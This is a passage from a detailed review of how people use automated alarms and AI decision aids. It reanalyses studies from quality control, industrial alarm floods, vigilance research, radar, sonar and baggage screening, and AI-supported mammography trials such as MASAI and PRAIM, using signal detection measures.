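Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms lowered reliance, which seems to contradict Dixon and colleagues. But Manzey and colleagues' experiments could hardly have shown such an effect, because they changed the base rate of failures and left the detector alone. As failures became more common, a smaller share of alarms were false and a larger share of green lights were wrong. Students who saw fewer false alarms therefore also had more reason to distrust a green light, which would have hidden any damage from false alarms. In the first experiment, most groups also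 had nothing to check, so distrusting a green light would have been pointless. Dixon and colleagues kept the number of failures constant and changed only the alarm's errors, so theirs is the better test of whether false alarms lower reliance.

### Accurate and inaccurate alarms in quality control

Wiczorek and Meyer measured how far people's thresholds lay from those they would have used alone, which neither of the studies above did. They asked 80 students in Tel Aviv to pick out faulty products, shown on screen as bars whose lengths tended to differ from those of intact products. Half of the products were faulty. Working alone, the students had an average d′ of 1.79. They then judged 200 products with an alarm that was right either 90 per cent of the time (a d′ of 2.6) or 70 per cent of the time (1.05). All of them practised with feedback, but only half kept finding out after each decision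 whether they had been right.

| Alarm and feedback | Compliance | Reliance | Best size of each shift | Team d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, with feedback | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.23 | 2.5 |
| 90% right, no feedback | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.23 | 2.0 |
| 70% right, with feedback | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1.6 |
| 70% right, no feedback | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.6 |

The column of best shifts applies the formulas above to a person with a d′ of 1.79. With the better alarm, students who got no feedback moved their thresholds too little, much like the people who judged dots in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. The students' team d′ of 2.0 was not significantly higher than their d′ when working alone. Feedback brought the shifts close to the best size and raised the team d′ to 2.5, still slightly below that of the alarm alone.

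The students did worse with the poorer alarm than without it. The alarm was less sensitive than they were, but if its errors were independent of theirs, the best threshold shifts would have given a team d′ of 1.98, a small gain over 1.79. Wiczorek and Meyer's conclusion that the students should have ignored the alarm therefore does not follow from its lower sensitivity. The students also moved their thresholds by roughly the right amount on average, so the size of the shift cannot explain the loss.

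More likely, the students sometimes copied the alarm without weighing it against what they saw. A person with a d′ of 1.79 who copied the poorer alarm on about a quarter of the products, and judged the rest alone, would appear to shift their threshold by about 0.4 in each direction and would have a team d′ of 1.6. Both figures are close to what Wiczorek and Meyer measured. Differences between students could have a similar effect if some shifted their thresholds far too much and others hardly at all.

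Students who trusted the alarm more after training later relied on it more when it showed green, but did not comply with it more when it showed red. Their confidence in their own decisions predicted neither. This counts against the idea that people follow a machine only when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect instead that people treat the alarm as a teammate, taking some of its advice even when that advice is poor and feeling they should contribute something themselves even when the alarm is better than they are.

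### Alarm floods in real plants

All of these experiments tested students using simple yes-or-no aids. A trained operator in a refinery or a nuclear control room knows the process far better, and an AI system might offer a diagnosis along with its alarm. Operators may also face many alarms at once.

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and lightning started a fire. Staff shut down most of the affected units that morning but kept the catalytic cracking unit running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator (HSE), flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. The liquid overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. One pipe failed,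 and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, roughly five hours after the storm first disrupted the plant.

HSE concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also blames poor maintenance, a plant change that nobody had properly assessed, screens that gave no overview of the process, and the attempt to keep the unit running. We therefore cannot tell from the accident how much harm the alarms did by themselves.

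An alarm flood differs from a high false alarm rate because many of the alarms may be correct. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* lists closely connected equipment, small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety as common sources of alarms that are of no use to the operator. When one failure sets off ten alarms in connected equipment, the operator gets much less information than ten independent gauges would provide, and a more sensitive detector on each pipe would not help much.

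A flood also leaves operators too little time to check every alarm, and checking was the remedy that worked best in the laboratory. If they do nothing else, someone who needs eight seconds to check an alarm can check at most seven a minute, and someone who needs 14 seconds can check four. Beyond that rate, operators have to ignore alarms or obey them unchecked. Checking also requires accurate information. The students Manzey and colleagues tested always saw the true state of the container, while the operators at Milford Haven had a display that showed a closed valve as open.

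*The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, an article by the consultancy Human Reliability, recommends EEMUA 191, alarm-system guidance from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and the alarm-system standard BS EN 62682. According to the article, operators with well-designed systems have fewer alarms, understand them faster and often spot a deviation before any alarm goes off. This is an observation from practice, not a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show whether fewer alarms or better displays made the difference.

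A plant can reduce its alarm rate by raising thresholds or by removing alarms that repeat information from other alarms. Raising thresholds will make it miss more faults, but removing repeated alarms does not have to. The plant could also grade alarms by how likely a fault is. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) combined this grading with checks of the underlying data. Alarm counts alone cannot show whether a plant has removed repeated alarms or stopped detecting faults.

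## What has been found in radar, sonar and security screening?

Operators in an alarm flood have too much to respond to, but people who search radar pictures, sonar scans or X-ray images of luggage more often have too little, and can work for hours without finding anything. Naval operators sometimes examine a whole set of sea-floor scans that contains no threat. To judge whether an aid helps these people, we need to know how they perform without one, and psychologists have disagreed about that since the 1960s.

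### Why detection falls during a long watch

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people watching for rare, brief signals missed more of them as time went on, and that the decline was clear after half an hour. His best-known test used a clock-like device whose hand occasionally moved two steps instead of one. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In one later laboratory study with about 30 signals an hour, the detection rate fell from about 67 per cent to just over 50 per cent in two hours.

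Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. For fifteen years most of them counted only hits, which could not reveal its cause. In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory and reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that d′ stayed the same while the criterion became more conservative. Jane Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants had to notice when a steadily moving clock hand briefly paused, found that d′ fell. Broadbent and Gregory's participants had not detected fewer signals over time, so there was no decline to explain. But they found a steady d′ again in 1965, with lights that flashed every 3.5 seconds.

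One proposed solution was the *event rate*, which is how many items a person has to judge per minute, whether or not they are signals. In 1965 Jane Mackworth found that people's d′ for slightly brighter flashes fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. Raja Parasuraman added a second condition in 1979. His participants heard 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing it with their memory of the usual tone. d′ fell only for those comparing loudness from memory at the faster rate. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four combinations of task and rate, so people almost certainly became more conservative in each.

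The 1995 meta-analysis mentioned earlier found a less consistent effect of event rate. A faster rate went with a larger loss of sensitivity in two kinds of task, including judgements of brightness or loudness from memory, but with a slightly smaller loss in two others. Some of the measured loss may also be an artefact of false alarm rates close to zero, as explained earlier.

The psychometric curves described earlier avoid part of that problem. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last parts of a watch by 99 young adults. The participants became more conservative, lost sensitivity and had more lapses of attention. An online follow-up with groups of 102 and 192 people, *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate* (Gyles, McCarley and Yamani, 2023), again found decisive evidence of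 a more conservative criterion and more lapses, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. The preprint on 356 people described above found evidence against a change in sensitivity, so the loss of sensitivity is the least certain of the three changes and may occur only in some tasks.

Each cause of the decline needs a different kind of aid. Suppose an operator with a d′ of 2 moves c from 0.5 to 1 during a watch. Hits fall from 69 to 50 per cent and false alarms from 7 to 2 per cent. An aid that only made the operator more willing to report would restore both the lost hits and the false alarms. If the operator had instead begun to daydream, an aid that caught their attention at the right moments could restore the hits with hardly any extra false alarms. Measured d′ would then rise, although the operator would see no better than before when attentive.

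### Cues on radar images

Military researchers have tested aids that draw a box around possible targets. One such study, *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), used images from synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed image of the ground. The 12 observers were volunteers at a US Air Force base. None had used radar in operations, though nine had taken part in earlier experiments with such images.

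Each of the 180 images contained a mobile Scud missile launcher, a truck that resembled it and a communications van. The observers had to click on the launcher. They saw every image once without help and once with four boxes that the aid had drawn. One of the boxes contained the launcher in two thirds of the images.

| Condition | Launcher found | d′ | Seconds per correct answer | Confidence (1 to 6) |
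|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 1.8 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Boxes, all images | 79% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Boxes on no vehicle | 71% | 1.6 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 80% | 1.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 2.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |

Overall, the aid did not change the observers' sensitivity (d′). The study does not report their response criterion (c). Every image contained a launcher and the observers always had to choose a location, so caution could hardly affect their scores, much as in Lawson's wartime radar experiments.

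See and colleagues conclude from the lower rows that an unreliable aid is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The unaided figure of 79 per cent covers all 180 images, while each of the last three rows covers only 60, and the images in which the software missed every vehicle may have been harder. On open ground, the observers found the launcher in every image in which all four boxes were wrong, compared with 95 per cent without boxes and 86 per cent with boxes on all three vehicles. Wrong boxes are unlikely to have helped them, so these results suggest that the sets differed in difficulty. The observers had also seen the same 60 images unaided, so a comparison within each set would have been fairer.

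Another reason the aid did so little is that its final stage, a program meant to classify the bright spots in the picture, produced no output because the developers lacked images to train it on. The boxes therefore marked the spots that stood out most from the background. A box could draw an observer's eye to a vehicle but could not show whether it was the launcher or the similar truck.

The boxes made people more confident. On the most cluttered ground, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8, while the share of launchers found went from 63 to 62 per cent. See and colleagues count the extra confidence as a benefit because they prefer operators who trust their own work to equally good ones who do not. But confidence also informs the decision whether to attack, and it becomes less useful for that if it rises when accuracy does not.

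Several earlier studies that See and colleagues review found that aids improved detection. In a 1986 radar simulation, operators working alone had a 67 per cent chance of picking out the target. An aid that put three false alarms on each image did not change that, but one with a single false alarm raised it to 90 per cent, and one with none raised it to 93 per cent. In a 1980 study, the aid always marked the true target, along with one, four or eight false ones. Operators did significantly better with the aid than alone only when it marked one false target.

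Two studies from 1990 and 1991 asked people to sort infrared pictures of ships into seven classes, with an aid that was right 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the time. In the first study, people identified more ships correctly with any of these aids than without one. In the second, the gain was significant only with the 70 and 90 per cent aids. Alarm thresholds matter little when people have to choose one of seven classes, so the gains show that operator and aid performed better together, though not necessarily that operators saw the ships better.

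Elliot Entin and his colleagues tested two aids using black silhouettes on a distorted background. Both aids marked 90 per cent of the targets, but one also marked 10 per cent of the other objects and the other marked 40 per cent, for d′ values of 2.56 and 1.53 respectively. People did better with either aid than alone. In a 1997 follow-up, they had more hits and fewer false alarms with the better aid than with the poorer one, so the aids differed in their effect on team sensitivity and not only on how readily people reported targets. Decisions took about a quarter longer with an aid, perhaps because people stopped to read its supporting information.

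### Mines, and an aid with a movable threshold

Designers of military target recognisers usually choose a liberal threshold, because a missed mine can sink a ship. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether operators should know about that choice. Their 70 participants recruited at Dalhousie University in Canada looked for mines in sonar images of the sea floor. The researchers had digitally added a mine to half of the images.

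The aid was right on 83 per cent of images at both settings, with a d′ of about 2. At the stricter setting it raised false alarms on 12 per cent of the images without mines and missed 22 per cent of the mines. At the more liberal setting it raised false alarms on 24 per cent and missed 10 per cent. The aid's c therefore fell from about 0.20 to −0.29. Before each block of images, the researchers told half of the participants the aid's false alarm rate and said that it might find more or fewer mines as a result. The other half did not know that anything had changed.

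| Participants | c with the stricter aid | c with the more liberal aid |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Informed | 1.12 | 1.09 |

Only the uninformed participants became significantly more liberal when the aid did, and their shift was less than a quarter as large as the aid's. Knocton and colleagues consider this shift undesirable, because mines had not become more common, and suggest automation bias as a cause. Participants could shift this way if they occasionally copied the aid, as in the word-puzzle example.

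The claim that the shift was harmful is less convincing. Half of the images contained mines, so if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best overall c is close to zero. In a real minefield it would probably be lower. All the participants were far too conservative by that standard, and the uninformed ones moved slightly closer to it, though for a poor reason.

The aid did not improve sensitivity. Participants were right on 70 per cent of images in a first block without the aid, 84 per cent in a second block without it, 81 per cent with the stricter aid and 82 per cent with the more liberal one. Their d′ was significantly lower with the more liberal aid than in the second unaided block. With only the first unaided block for comparison, an experimenter would have attributed the improvement from practice to the aid.

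Higher accuracy was possible. Two neutral observers who are each right about 84 per cent of the time and make independent errors could reach roughly 90 per cent if one of them made ideal use of the other's yes-or-no verdict. Any errors that the novice and the recogniser shared would lower that figure. Telling people the false alarm rate made them trust the aid more but did not significantly improve their detection.

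### Support that takes the base rate into account

The recogniser in the mine experiment classified each image but left participants to choose their own threshold. McCarley, Knight and Fletcher (2024), in *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement*, tested an aid that also set the threshold. Their participants identified signals from several scale readings, a simplified version of how a military operator classifies a contact. Some kinds of signal were more common than others, so a neutral threshold would have been wrong. The aid combined the readings and the base rates optimally.

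With this support, people's criteria moved towards the best position. When readings changed during a trial, people also became better at combining them, which counts as a gain in sensitivity because they were using the evidence better.

The experiment was a favourable test of the aid in one respect. The aid used all the available readings perfectly, so participants could do no better than copy its answer every time. A real recogniser makes mistakes that an operator may be able to catch. Even so, the result fits the evidence that people working alone adjust too little for base rates. Software can easily make that adjustment if the base rate is known, but it seldom is for mines or enemy aircraft.

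### Sonar operators awake for 24 hours

Most of the experiments so far used novices who were presumably well rested. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty US military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. The participants searched sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. The sessions began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day.

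An aid drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the operators had to accept or reject each one. The aid missed some targets and marked some harmless objects. Smith and colleagues withhold the rates of these errors because they match those of equipment in service. Each operator worked four sessions, two of them in the daytime, and had the aid in all but one of the daytime sessions.

By the last session the operators rated their sleepiness at about 8 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with about 4 during the day. A wristband that estimated alertness from movement and sleep gave them an average score of 58 out of 100, where a score below 70 indicates a high risk of fatigue-related error.

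| Session | Hit rate | Sensitivity (A′) | Bias (B″) | Accuracy of confidence | Trust in the aid (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no aid | 78.7% | 0.55 | −0.48 | 0.74 | – |
| Day, with aid | 79.4% | 0.58 | −0.62 | 0.75 | 3.40 |
| After midnight, with aid | 80.5% | 0.61 | −0.52 | 0.71 | 3.20 |
| Next morning, with aid | 78.3% | 0.61 | −0.47 | 0.70 | 2.91 |

Neither sensitivity nor bias changed reliably between daytime work with and without the aid, or between rested and tired sessions with it. Trust in the aid declined, and so did the accuracy of the operators' confidence, which measures how well their confidence ratings separated correct reports from false alarms. A value of 1 would mean that they were always more confident when they were right, and 0.5 that their confidence was useless for telling the two apart. Confidence accuracy fell because tired operators were more confident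 in their false alarms, while their confidence in hits stayed the same.

Smith and colleagues did not test whether the aid protected operators from fatigue, because nobody worked without it when tired. Operators in one of their earlier studies also kept up their performance overnight without any aid, and they think training and experience better explain the sustained performance. The tired sessions always came last, so practice could have hidden some of the decline caused by fatigue. This order also makes the fall in trust hard to interpret, because operators may have lost trust because they were exhausted or because they had seen the aid make more mistakes.

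The sensitivity figures also need careful interpretation. An A′ of 0.55 is close to guessing, and the reported false alarm rate of about 80 per cent by day seems implausibly high for trained personnel. The scoring is probably the cause. Operators got a false alarm for marking a rock as a target, but no correct rejection for ignoring one. They got correct rejections only for recognising other types of target and, in sessions with the aid, for rejecting its wrong circles. The false alarm rate therefore does not measure how often operators mistook ordinary sea floor for a threat. It also has a different meaning with and without the aid, which weakens the comparison between them. Each search area contained only five targets of the main type, so one extra hit raised an operator's hit rate by 20 percentage points.

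By day the operators accepted, on average, about 78 per cent of the correct circles and 27 per cent of the wrong ones. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 for telling good advice from bad, compared with about 1.7 after midnight and 1.6 the next morning. The operators evidently did not accept circles blindly, even when they were tired. A commander would have more reason to worry about the confidence ratings, because the navy uses them to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected mine.

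### Professional baggage screeners

Airport screeners have even more practice at their task. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students who were beginners. Both groups looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of which contained a weapon. Half of each group had an aid that they could set to frame the suspicious object, frame the whole bag or give no advice.

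| Group | d′ | c | Weapons marked in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without aid | 2.29 | 0.43 | 74% |
| Screeners with aid | 2.33 | 0.17 | 78% |
| Students without aid | 1.15 | 0.63 | 42% |
| Students with aid | 1.49 | 0.30 | 57% |

For the students, both measures moved: they detected weapons better and became more liberal. For the professionals, only the criterion moved. Their averages correspond to a rise in hits from about 76 to 84 per cent and a rise in false alarms from about 6 to 9 per cent, which they could have achieved without an aid by being a little less cautious. (In their discussion, Chavaillaz and colleagues describe the aided participants as giving fewer "target" answers. Their own figures show the opposite, since a lower c means more such answers.)

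The experiment had 15 screeners in each condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The difference in d′ was 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Three of the 15 screeners given the aid kept it switched off throughout, which would have reduced any measured effect.

The aid sometimes flagged a harmless bag, or framed the wrong object in a bag that did contain a weapon, but it flagged every bag that contained one. A screener could therefore have cleared every unflagged bag without missing a weapon. The screeners who used the aid still reported a weapon in about 4 per cent of unflagged bags, and all of these reports were false alarms. They had been told only that the aid might sometimes fail, so they could not know that unflagged bags never contained weapons.

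Guns and knives are also fairly easy for professionals to detect, and the screeners Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested gained much from an aid only when they did less well without it. The lack of improvement here may be due more to how easy the weapons were to detect than to the participants' expertise, so it does not establish that experts cannot benefit from an aid.

### Alarms in the wrong place

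Many airports use software designed to detect only explosives, while the screener also has to find guns and knives. If the software marks a harmless bottle in a bag that contains a knife, it has flagged a dangerous bag for the wrong reason. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) call this a *miscue* and test how it affects professional screeners.

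The analysis included 99 screeners, who each judged 534 realistic bags. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The software flagged 48 of the bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. For one group of screeners, all the incorrect alarms were on harmless bags. For a second group, all were miscues, which marked the wrong place in a bag that contained a gun or a knife. A third group had 16 of each.

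The screeners whose incorrect alarms were on harmless bags found significantly more knives than either group with miscues, by about 8 percentage points. Miscues had less effect on the detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. All three groups found at least 90 per cent of the bombs, although the software flagged only 75 per cent.

Even in the group with the most miscues, only half of the knives were in bags with a miscue. If the whole loss came from those bags, the screeners in that group missed about 16 percentage points more of the knives in them. This may be because people stop searching once they have dealt with the alarm. The screeners recognised many of the miscues as mistakes, so they could correctly reject the advice and still overlook the knife.

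Huegli and colleagues do not report d′ or c. Hits for knives fell while the false alarm rate did not differ significantly between the groups, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity than a change of threshold. However, the false alarm rate covers all kinds of reported object, so it cannot show whether screeners became more cautious about knives in particular. The experiment shows that alarms harm detection more in some places than in others, but because every group used the software, it cannot show whether the screeners would have found more knives without it.

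Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to mislead people more when prohibited items are rare, so the problem could be worse at a real checkpoint. Almost a quarter of the bags in the experiment contained a prohibited item, while at airports the share is usually 2 to 4 per cent, even including the artificial threats that managers insert to test screeners.

They recommend that screeners still inspect every image themselves, but send every bag the software flags for a further search instead of deciding from the screen whether the alarm is right. If that search includes opening the bag, a miscue may even help, because an officer looking for a bomb that isn't there has a good chance of finding the knife. The drawback is the time spent on harmless bags. At the experiment's false alarm rate, officers would have to search about 70 of every 1,000. The systems that Huegli and colleagues describe as already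 in use at airports raise false alarms on 6 to 20 per cent of bags, although newer computed tomography scanners could soon bring that below 5 per cent.

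## What has been found in medical screening?

Unlike an airport, a breast screening programme eventually learns about many of the signals it missed, because overlooked cancers cause symptoms or appear on a later scan. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram (a breast X-ray), which is called *double reading*. If the programme finds something suspicious, it *recalls* the woman for further tests. The recall is the alarm, and it is a hit if she has cancer and a false alarm if she does not.

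### How to read a screening result

Screening studies usually report how many cancers a programme finds and how many women it recalls, both per 1,000 women screened. The recalled women include those whose cancers were found, so subtracting the cancers from the recalls gives the number of false alarms.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. It finds 56 of the cancers and recalls 298 healthy women. After it introduces an AI system, it finds 64 cancers. Whether the system improved detection or only lowered the threshold for recall depends on how many healthy women the programme now recalls.

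| Result | Cancers found | False alarms | Recalls | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 56 | 298 | 354 | 2.41 |
| After, if only the threshold moved | 64 | 585 | 649 | 2.41 |
| After, if the threshold moved and sensitivity rose | 64 | 400 | 464 | 2.59 |
| After, if false alarms stayed the same | 64 | 298 | 362 | 2.72 |

Lowering the threshold alone would have produced about 36 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the programme finds more cancers without recalling more women, team sensitivity has almost certainly risen. If both detections and recalls rise, a lower threshold may explain the whole change, but the third row shows that it need not. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the extra false alarms with the number that a lower threshold alone would have produced.

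Calculating d′ also requires the number of missed cancers. Researchers estimate it from *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. The estimate is imperfect because some interval cancers were not yet visible at screening, and some missed cancers grow so slowly that nobody finds them within the interval.

### The older software

Programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms, known as *computer-aided detection* (CAD), are much older than current AI systems. The US regulator first approved CAD for mammography in 1998, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. By 2002 the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid were paying for it, and by 2008 American radiologists used it on 74 per cent of mammograms.

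In an early study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that screening had passed as clear. Thirty-one of the women later developed interval cancers. With CAD, 17 of the 19 identified more of the cancers, but all 19 recalled more of the healthy women.

Two large American studies then examined CAD in everyday practice. Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared results before and after seven centres installed it. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms that radiologists had read with CAD to those read without it, using more than 600,000 in total. The d′ and c in the table follow from each study's hit and false alarm rates.

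| Study | CAD | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 radiologists, old mammograms | No | 32.2% | 16.9% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| | Yes | 42.1% | 23.9% | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Fenton and colleagues | No | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| | Yes | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| Lehman and colleagues | No | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| | Yes | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |

In the first two studies, almost all of the change was in the alarm threshold. The rise in hits at Fenton's seven centres was too small to rule out chance. Fenton's team also compared ROC curves across all the centres in their study and found lower overall accuracy with CAD. In Lehman's data, neither quantity changed much.

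One reason CAD added so little is that it marked most cases, including those without cancer. In the study of old mammograms, it placed an average of 2.8 marks on each case and marked 82 per cent of the cases without cancer. If a radiologist with a d′ of 2.15 treated any mark as an alarm, and the software marked every cancer, the best shift in the radiologist's threshold after an alarm would be only ln(1/0.82)/2.15, or about 0.09. The position of a mark carries some extra information, but radiologists had little reason to take the marks seriously.

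CAD may have done more harm by leaving cancers unmarked. Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, reported a study in which the hit rate for cancers that CAD marked was 82.7 per cent without it and 83.1 per cent with it, while the rate for unmarked cancers fell from 37.4 to 30.1 per cent. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a laboratory experiment in which students were also much less likely to find a target if the software had not marked it, especially when only 10 per cent of images contained one. The experimenters suspected that the students applied a more conservative criterion to unmarked items.

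An average can also hide differences between readers. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. The original study had found no significant average effect. CAD raised the hit rate on the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 readers who were worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. It lowered the hit rate on the difficult cancers by 14.5 points for the six best readers.

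The evidence for the loss among the best readers comes from six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose how to divide the groups after seeing the data. Still, one would expect this loss if the absence of a mark from the aid discourages these readers from reporting faint signs that only they could have seen.

None of this software used the deep neural networks behind current systems, so its record is a poor guide to what they can do.

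### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on current AI comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

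| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| d′ (calculated from the two rates) | 3.03 | 2.81 |

The hit rate rose significantly and the false alarm rate did not change, so the team's sensitivity improved. Because the false alarm rates are equal, this conclusion does not depend on the widths of the two distributions. To reach a hit rate of 80.5 per cent by lowering their threshold alone, the radiologists in the control group would have had to accept a false alarm rate of about 2.6 per cent, or 11 more healthy women recalled per 1,000.

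*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which recalls rose from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent while the false alarm rate was 1.5 per cent in both groups. The programme recalled more women because it found more cancers. The recall rate alone could have wrongly suggested a lower threshold.

The results for interval cancers are less conclusive. There were 12 per cent fewer with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This was enough to show, as the trial had set out to do, that AI would not raise the number by more than 20 per cent.

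AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but prevented only about 0.2 interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would have stayed hidden for at least two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm, so finding them would be *overdiagnosis*. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. In the final results, the hit rate was also higher for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue and are the main source of worry about overdiagnosis.

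A slow-growing cancer is still a signal, so overdiagnosis does not erase the gain in detection, though it matters a great deal to the women. The published hit rates may even understate the gain. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, and doctors found nearly 8 per 1,000 in total in the AI group. If the control group had as many, its radiologists found only 63 per cent of them, which gives a d′ of 2.50.

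But it is unclear exactly what improved, because the trial changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, what they knew about each woman's risk, and where they looked, all at the same time. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes. The overall reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists to look at.

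Sorting can raise team sensitivity even if no radiologist gets better at detecting cancer. In the study of different versions, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. If a tenth of all women get that score and screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about 52 in every 1,000 women with the top score have such a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 of the others. A second reader is far more useful in the top-score group, and both readers have good reason to lower their threshold for that group and raise it for the others, as the contingent criterion model prescribes.

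MASAI cannot show how much of the gain came from sorting, shifts in threshold or the marks. Separating these effects would require more groups of women, for example one in which the AI sorted the mammograms but showed the radiologists nothing.

### The PRAIM study

PRAIM was larger than MASAI, and its data can be used to partly break down the gain, but it was not a randomised trial. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use an AI system called Vara MG. The system's maker employed some of the researchers. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists had used the system.

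The system tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as normal. It also had a *safety net* that alerted radiologists when they had judged an examination to be clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The AI provided no assessment of the examinations in between.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
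|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| False alarms, adjusted | 30.7 | 32.6 |
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| False alarms, raw | 38.1 | 32.4 |

The adjusted figures point to a clear gain in sensitivity, with more cancers detected and slightly fewer false alarms. PRAIM has no data on interval cancers yet, so estimating d′ requires an assumption about the hit rate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* gives a hit rate of about 70 to 72 per cent for the German programme in earlier years. If that rate also held for the women screened without AI, about 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, and d′ rose from 2.40 to 2.85 with AI.

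The raw figures look quite different, with more cancers and many more false alarms, so the case for better detection in PRAIM depends on the adjustment. Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust, because radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their work list, and some read those examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. Some teams also used the AI much more than others. The researchers therefore had to abandon their original analysis plan, and gave most weight to comparisons in which the same pair of readers was about equally likely to use the AI or not.

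Several other methods gave similar results. In a check where the AI could have had no effect, the analysis correctly found almost no difference in cancer detection. But the margin of error in that check was about 10 per cent either way, which is large compared with the estimated benefit of 17.6 per cent. MASAI is a smaller study, but it is more convincing because it was randomised.

PRAIM is more useful for showing where the extra cancers detected come from. The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. That is 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000. About 38 per cent of the women recalled through the safety net had cancer, compared with 15 per cent of women recalled without AI, so the alerts were much better than a general lowering of the threshold would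 have been.

Eisemann and colleagues say that radiologists would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. But the other radiologist might have flagged some of them, and one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to a conference of radiologists. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts radiologists rejected had cancer.
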